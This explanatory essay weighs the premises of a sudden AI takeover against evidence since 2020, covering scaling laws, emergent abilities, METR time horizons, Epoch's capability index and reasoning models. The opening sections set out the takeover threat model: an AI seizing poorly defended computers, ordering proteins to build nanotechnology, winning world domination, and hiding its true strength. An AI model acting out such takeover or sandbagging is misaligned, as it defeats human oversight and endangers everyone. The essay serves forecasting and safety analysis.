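# Evidence since 2020 on the premises of sudden AI takeover

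## What does the sudden-takeover scenario assume?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and whether one system or many will end up dominant. In the sudden-takeover scenario, the period is so short, and the gains so concentrated, that a single AI can overpower everyone else before anyone reacts. The best-known accounts of the scenario are *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* and *Superintelligence*. The first collects blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the scenario in late 2008. The second, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is more systematic. All three wrote before large language models existed, so they had to guess at things that researchers have since been able to measure.

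### The scenario

In the scenario, a project builds an AI that is about as good as a human at designing AI. The AI improves its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of the progress. Its ability then rises rapidly. Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), expected this to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which it might obtain by ordering custom proteins over the internet. It then has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Outsiders find out too late, and in the fastest version, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*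 (2014) warns, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length alone. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a reader's guide to Bostrom's book, gives his categories as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Later writers shifted the boundaries. From here on, a fast takeoff lasts hours to months, which is too short for outsiders to respond. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world for years before far stronger AI exists. A slow takeoff can still be very quick by historical standards, and Bostrom would have called many of them moderate.

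### Five premises

The story depends on five claims about the world:

1. Ability jumps, or rises very steeply.
2. A small or secret project can lead.
3. Rivals cannot catch up in time.
4. AI research done by AI feeds on itself.
5. Little warning comes first.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives several reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI capability. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only a few times larger, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, past which a few last changes bring enormous gains. More hardware could also produce a jump, since a slowly self-improving AI might take over poorly defended computers or rent a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, that could be enough to start runaway growth. Writers on takeoff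 call such a store of unused resources an overhang. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a commenter gave what seems the right reply, that builders would use any cheap hardware and any readable text on the way up to human level, so little would remain unused when they got there.

The small-project premise came from Yudkowsky's view that algorithms matter far more to intelligence than hardware does. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes a rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". On that view, somebody working in a basement could be the first to build one. Bostrom was more guarded. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his argument that a small team might succeed if most of the needed insights were already public and somebody only had to put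 them together. Authorities would find it hard to trace a project designed to be secret from the start. Bostrom also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A very small group could still control the outcome at a company with thousands of employees. If small projects turn out to be unable to succeed, that would therefore weaken the scenario's assumption of secrecy more than its assumption of concentrated power.

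Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A three-month lead would be decisive if takeoff lasted a week, but would matter little if it lasted ten years. Yudkowsky also expected the gap to last because AIs with different internal designs would have difficulty exchanging what they had learned, so improvements would stay with whoever made them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries, and sharing to become easy.

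In a reply to Grace's guide, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that small groups with a technological edge normally lose to big ones because the rest of the world does so much more research. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that a project need not match the whole economy, since it could target the world's armies or steal. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of such a dominant firm. Christiano allowed an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump, so the claim about rivals depends heavily on the claim about steepness.

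The engine of the whole scenario is the feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement: AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Yudkowsky explained it with a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year collects $10, then another $10, then another. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets exponential growth. When an AI improves the very algorithms it uses for improving things, the output pipe runs back into the input pipe. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either fizzle out or explode, because keeping to a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Bostrom wrote the same idea as a fraction:

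rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, the effort grows with the AI's own ability. Whether the difficulty grows as quickly is a question for the mathematics of self-improvement.

Grace did not think that Bostrom's argument held as it stood. Suppose, for example, that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a feedback effect to notice. For feedback to become the main driver of progress, the product must do a large share of the work of improving itself. Bostrom gave reasons to expect effort on AI to increase, but Grace objected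 that effort on all sorts of projects increases without any of them outgrowing the world.

The last premise is that a takeover would come without warning. This follows partly from the other premises, since outsiders would see little of a rapid rise in capability inside a secret project. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out Yudkowsky's separate reasons for it. Regulators can keep capable AI out of cars and hospitals for years, so it leaves little trace in the economy, and an AI with hostile aims has a motive to look weaker than it is. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky mainly expected ordinary economic growth right up to a sudden end.

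### The gradualist alternative

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that growth could become startlingly fast. Hanson saw a history of steady growth interrupted by rare shifts to a much faster pace, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another shift might be due, and that it would take a few years at most and bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the word "fast" in the phrase "fast, local increase in capability", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, because he thought minds, like cities, work by getting a great many details right. New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized it, yet nobody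 expects a theorist to discover the secret of cities and build one that conquers the rest.

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, the essay argues, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already enormously useful. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first completing a four-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%.

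The word "slow" misleads people here. Christiano argued that slow takeoff means larger effects *earlier*, because weaker systems have already upended the economy by the time the strongest one appears. Yudkowsky called that wording disingenuous because it compares the two scenarios at the moment superintelligence comes within reach, and gradualists usually expect that moment to come later. His objection seems fair about calendar dates, but it doesn't affect Christiano's practical claim that the most dangerous systems arrive in a world that is already in upheaval and may have begun to respond.

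Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans is evidence for fast takeoff. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly increase those abilities. AI companies, he said, constantly look for useful abilities and would find such easy gains along the way. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a modest change to a brain's design can open up many fields at once, whatever the process was selecting for. Neither treated the matter as settled, and Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

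### When, how steeply, and in whose hands

People often confuse three questions: when powerful AI arrives, how steeply ability rises after that, and how concentrated it is. The answers can vary independently. Hanson combined very fast growth with wide distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) defends roughly the opposite pairing, gradual growth with concentrated power. Tom Davidson models takeoff in terms of computing power and gets a smooth but alarming curve. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

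A piece of evidence can therefore change one answer without changing the others. If a model passes a difficult exam ten years ahead of forecasts, that is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. It is only weak evidence about steepness unless the pace itself has changed, since a steady trend that everyone underestimated would produce the same surprise. If three more companies pass the exam within two months, that is evidence about concentration but hardly affects the expected dates. Steepness also has two parts. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows, and Yudkowsky's point about regulators is a reason the impact might lag far behind.

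### How developers make a model

A modern language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers feed it huge amounts of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly in ways that would have improved the predictions. Pretraining the largest models takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

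The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A grader scores its attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chips spend much of their time in this stage producing the attempts. The last stage is use, when the parameters normally stay fixed and the chips just run the model. More chips at this stage allow more copies to work at once, or more reasoning on each problem.

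Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token for pretraining, and two for running the finished model. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same amount of arithmetic would let the finished model write 30 trillion tokens. If pretraining lasted 100 days, those chips could then run about 70,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. (Real chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true number would be lower.)

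This arithmetic favors the steep rise in the old scenario in one way, because a lab that trains one good AI researcher can run thousands of copies almost at once. But the scenario is weakened by the warehouse of chips the lab needs first, and by the fact that pretraining has already used much of the text that a new AI was expected to read in an afternoon. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed. Researchers track this with effective compute, which Davidson's slides define as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

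### How evidence bears on a premise

A finding supports a premise if the finding is more likely when the premise is true than when it is false. The larger the ratio of those two probabilities, the stronger the support.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 30% chance to the premise that AI ability jumps, and then five years of measurements show steady progress. If the premise is true, such a record still has a 40% chance, because the jump may come later. If the premise is false, the chance is 80%. Out of 100 possible worlds, the premise is true in 30, and 12 of those show the steady record. It is false in 70, and 56 of those show it. The premise therefore holds in 12 of the 68 worlds with a steady record, so the 30% should fall to about 18%. This is a meaningful drop, but it is far from refuting the premise.

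*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* applies the same idea informally, by asking whether later events would have surprised Hanson's believers or Yudkowsky's more. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer by hand as millions of logical statements, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it. Cyc achieved little, which favors Yudkowsky. The evidence on hardware favors Hanson. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning training runs doubled about every six months, and performance rose with it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind could run on a 1996 desktop computer.

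Some findings give no reason to change an estimate of the scenario's probability. If the five years had shown only that AI got better, a 30% estimate would stay at 30%, because both sides would have given that result perhaps a 95% chance. Ordinary economic growth is nearly as uninformative about Yudkowsky's version of the scenario, since he expected it to continue until the takeover and gradualists also expect it while AI is still weak.

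## Has AI capability grown smoothly or in jumps?

The claim that AI capability grows in jumps is the easiest of the scenario's five premises to check. Since 2020, researchers have plotted the performance of language models against the compute used to train them.

### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is a penalty for poor prediction: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance pays 0.69, and one that gives it 10% pays 2.30. Loss turned out to follow a power law:

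L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that budget, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. The formula held as compute varied by a factor of a hundred million. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the proportions of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Loss changed by only a few percent across a 40-fold range. This is some evidence against the idea that one clever design change opens an enormous gap, although every variation kept the transformer's basic design.

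Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. This was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. An idea can therefore produce a visible step in capability with no extra compute, though this step was modest and the researchers published the idea behind it.

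Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the curve a floor, because some of what people write next is unpredictable for any model. Their fitting software stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed when they reconstructed the data. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions are 0.081 and 0.075, for a total loss of 1.97. With ten times the compute, they shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, for a total of 1.92. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the sum of the two fractions, falls by a third, but the geometric average of the probability given to the right token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%.

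Scaling laws are fits to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep-learning theory, treats them as local empirical models whose slope can change between regimes. They also relate loss to compute, not to time. If a lab suddenly trained a model with a hundred times more compute than anyone else, the model would be further down the same smooth curve, but a plot of loss against date would show a jump.

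### Why smooth loss can hide uneven ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the probability a model assigns to those answers rises from 10% to nearly 100%, the model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.0002.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no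 better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times the training compute, later beat chance.

"Sudden" here refers to change with training compute rather than time. PaLM's score on that test jumped between a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and one trained with ten times as much. If compute doubles every six months, as it did for large training runs in the 2010s, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

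In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the leaps came from the scoring. Most of these tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all of a ten-digit answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average wrong digits out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
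|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The middle column falls by one digit at a time. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would most likely score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The improvement was gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Even the small models beat chance when they scored whole answers but used many more test questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image models seem to have emergent abilities by scoring them harshly.

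Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they argued that the improvement in loss doesn't explain why accuracy later rises sharply or predict when it will. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Both sides have a point, and for the takeover question all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a ten-step cyberattack that breaks down at step seven doesn't reach its goal. Smooth progress in underlying skills can therefore produce a real threshold in what a model can do to the world. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* goes too far in concluding from Schaeffer and colleagues' work that artificial general intelligence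 will be foreseeable. Schaeffer and colleagues found the gradual measure after the fact, for tasks that people already knew to test. Getting advance notice of a dangerous ability requires picking the right task and the right partial score beforehand.

### Two measures of general ability

Models approach the maximum score on a single exam within a few years, so tracking progress for longer requires a different measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same set, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. If a model succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour.

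The research group Epoch AI combines many exams into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Each model gets an ability c, and each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a steepness s, which together predict a score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks. The current version uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

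The figures below come from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The ECI series starts in December 2021 because earlier models were tested on too few of the same benchmarks.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | none | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 39 minutes |
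| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

From GPT-3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 11 times, or once every six months. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024, even though its method uses no dates or compute figures that could force that shape. The two measures also agree fairly well. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, and the 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came with 4.7 doublings. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so smooth progress can still be fast.

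Progress looks less smooth over shorter periods. For more than a year after GPT-4, the longest time horizon in METR's data rose only from 5 minutes to 9, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled it. The error bars are also wide, running from under 2 hours to over 20 hours for Opus 4.5.

Both measures are more reliable at some capability levels than at others. By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 blog analysis, quotes METR's explanation that it stopped highlighting exact estimates above 16 hours because only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long or longer. The ECI has no maximum, but it needs harder exams as models improve, and developers can tune their models to the exams it uses.

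The index also combines many skills into one number. Epoch AI's Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, compared with 167 in software for Claude Fable 5.1. The difference in skills between models and people is greater. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most humans do very well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. An average like this could stay on trend while one skill improved suddenly, and a takeover might need only a few skills. The index can also overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an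 employee.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but did not make generally available. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, the company's earlier models lie along a straight line, and Mythos Preview is well above that line.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the figure in its title from Anthropic's estimates of the slope. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, which is 4.28 times as steep. Two months at that pace equals 8.6 months at the old one. This estimate is fragile because the new slope rests on one new model and two months of data. The blog post also gives the two scores, read off Anthropic's graph, as about 153 and 161, and a gain of 8 points would take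 six months at the old pace. If the break comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the speedup is 1.86 times.

METR's measurement is inconclusive. Based on the fastest slope, the blog predicted a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At a stricter 80% success rate, where METR has more suitable tasks, the horizon rose from 1 hour 10 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes. That is a big gain for two months, though much smaller than the predicted one.

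An earlier jump of this size did not lead to a lasting change of pace. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 beat a record less than seven weeks old by almost 9 points in early 2022, which was about a year's progress at the pace of the time. GPT-4 set the next record a year later. The size of the GPT-3.5 jump is very uncertain because few exams cover models that old.

Among the explanations proposed for Mythos Preview's gains, the one that would matter most for a sudden takeover is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic denied this. It interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains to human work done without significant AI help, but admitted it could not publish the details that would prove this.

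Unusually large training compute is a more ordinary possible explanation for the jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts for a leading model in 2026, so compute can explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models were below that trend. Leaks describing a new tier of models larger than Opus suggest that they may have been, as does Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview and which returned to the earlier capability trend. If the model's size explains the jump, ability may have risen smoothly with compute while compute itself rose suddenly.

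Tuning to internal benchmarks could also have inflated the score. The writer Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had published no official score for the model and that outsiders placed it on trend in the public index. But Anthropic measured its earlier models the same way, so tuning explains the jump only if it suddenly increased a lot.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides evidence on hacking from outside Anthropic. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them from other organizations, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's lead was in writing working exploits for known flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. This pattern fits all-or-nothing scoring, where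 small gains on each step can produce a large gain in the score, because an exploit works only if every step does.

The jump was probably real and worth roughly half a year of progress. Yudkowsky's scenario, by comparison, fits decades of technological progress into weeks. The jump also doesn't seem to have started a new trend across the industry. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 in November 2025. Extending the trend of the preceding year and a half, about 15.5 points a year, gives 166 by late August 2026, which matches the score of GPT-6 Astra, the record holder before the November models. METR has found signs of acceleration at Anthropic, but that is a separate question from whether the whole industry has sped up.

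### Does a smooth past count against a later jump?

Believers in fast takeoff can reply that this evidence doesn't contradict their view. In Bostrom's account, the steep rise begins only at the crossover, the point when AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Until then, humans do most of the research at a human pace, so progress should be smooth whether or not a fast takeoff follows.

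The reply weakens a simple extrapolation. In the earlier invented example, five years of steady progress lowered the estimated probability of the premise from 30% to 18%, assuming that such a record had only a 40% chance of occurring if the premise was true. If the believer expects a jump only after the crossover, that chance should be about 75%, and the estimate falls only from 30% to 29%.

But it protects only part of the original case. Neither Yudkowsky's threshold for general intelligence nor a hardware overhang depends on AI doing research. Either could have produced a jump at any point in the last six years, as the time horizon grew from 9 seconds to at least 16 hours, but neither did. The threshold could still lie at a higher level of capability, but the lack of a jump so far should lower confidence that it does.

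The reply also gets weaker as AI does more of the research. If Christiano is right that mediocre AI researchers come before great ones, the feedback should at first speed up progress gradually, and a steady trend while AI's share of the research grows is evidence against a sharp acceleration. The earlier record would be uninformative only if AI went suddenly from contributing little to contributing nearly everything.

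The reply is untestable if its proponents always place the jump just past the current level of automation, because no measurement can then count against it until the takeover happens or fails to happen. Proponents can avoid this by naming a level in advance. For example, they could predict that once AI does most of the research at a frontier lab, the ECI will climb several times faster than 15 points a year within twelve months. The test would have to include models that the lab has not released, because the acceleration would appear in those first.

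## Have reinforcement learning and shorter release cycles sped progress up?

The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in 2024 by two measures, time horizons and the ECI. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning. The sudden-takeover scenario requires a jump in ability, which a new training method could cause, but this one sped up progress without producing a jump.

### How a model learns to reason

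Until 2024, labs mostly used reinforcement learning to make models helpful and polite, with people's preferences as the grade. Reasoning models come from tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a detailed early recipe, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem, each with its working and a final answer.
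2. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage": its score minus the average score of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become slightly more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

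If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without giving it examples of reasoning. Attempts that happen to include checking a result or abandoning a dead end are right more often, so training makes those steps more common. Longer reasoning also allows more computation, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token.

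Much of the recent progress seems to depend on models writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them do this. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the time horizons are hard to compare, but the growth is far slower than METR finds for models that can reason at length.

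### o1 and R1-Zero

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, compared models on the AIME, an American high-school math contest. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, averaged 12% with one attempt per problem. The full o1, released in December, averaged 74%, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

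DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, published in January 2025, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took its pretrained V3 model and trained it on problems whose answers could be checked, with no human-written examples of reasoning. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was scored. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began the training of its released model, R1, with a small set of readable examples.

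All this was remarkably cheap. DeepSeek later reported about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, against 2.79 million for training V3, which is 3.6%. A lab starting from such a small share can scale up very quickly at first. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning 3:

| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | |
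| 30 | 130 | 1.3 times |
| 300 | 400 | 3.1 times |
| 3,000 | 3,100 | 7.8 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about a quarter to total training compute. The third multiplies the total almost eightfold, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the lab's whole compute budget. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, because a 10,000-token attempt is only marked right or wrong as a whole, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token.

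### From contest problems to open ones

By late 2026, reasoning models could solve problems far harder than those in high-school contests. In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models then solved fewer than 2%. By September 2026 the best models solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

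FrontierMath problems have known answers, but on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made headway on roughly 9%. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. Later that month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Dan Kagan-Kans's November 2026 article "I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with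 the AI revolution" reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof and that the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In the committee's report, "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

Proof checking could also help labs extend reinforcement learning. A program that verifies proofs can grade attempts at problems nobody has solved, so labs could keep training models that have already solved every problem with a known answer.

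### How much steeper is the trend?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and gave METR's first estimate of the pace, a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time that accompanied this update at about 3.6 months.

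| When METR estimated it | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months |

A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. At 3.6 months, the yearly factor is 10.

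Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. People had also completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the human times for the rest are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the true doubling time could be different.

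The time-horizon scale also distorts measured progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024, which could have exaggerated their progress. But progress remained fast afterward. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in just under a year, doubling about every four months.

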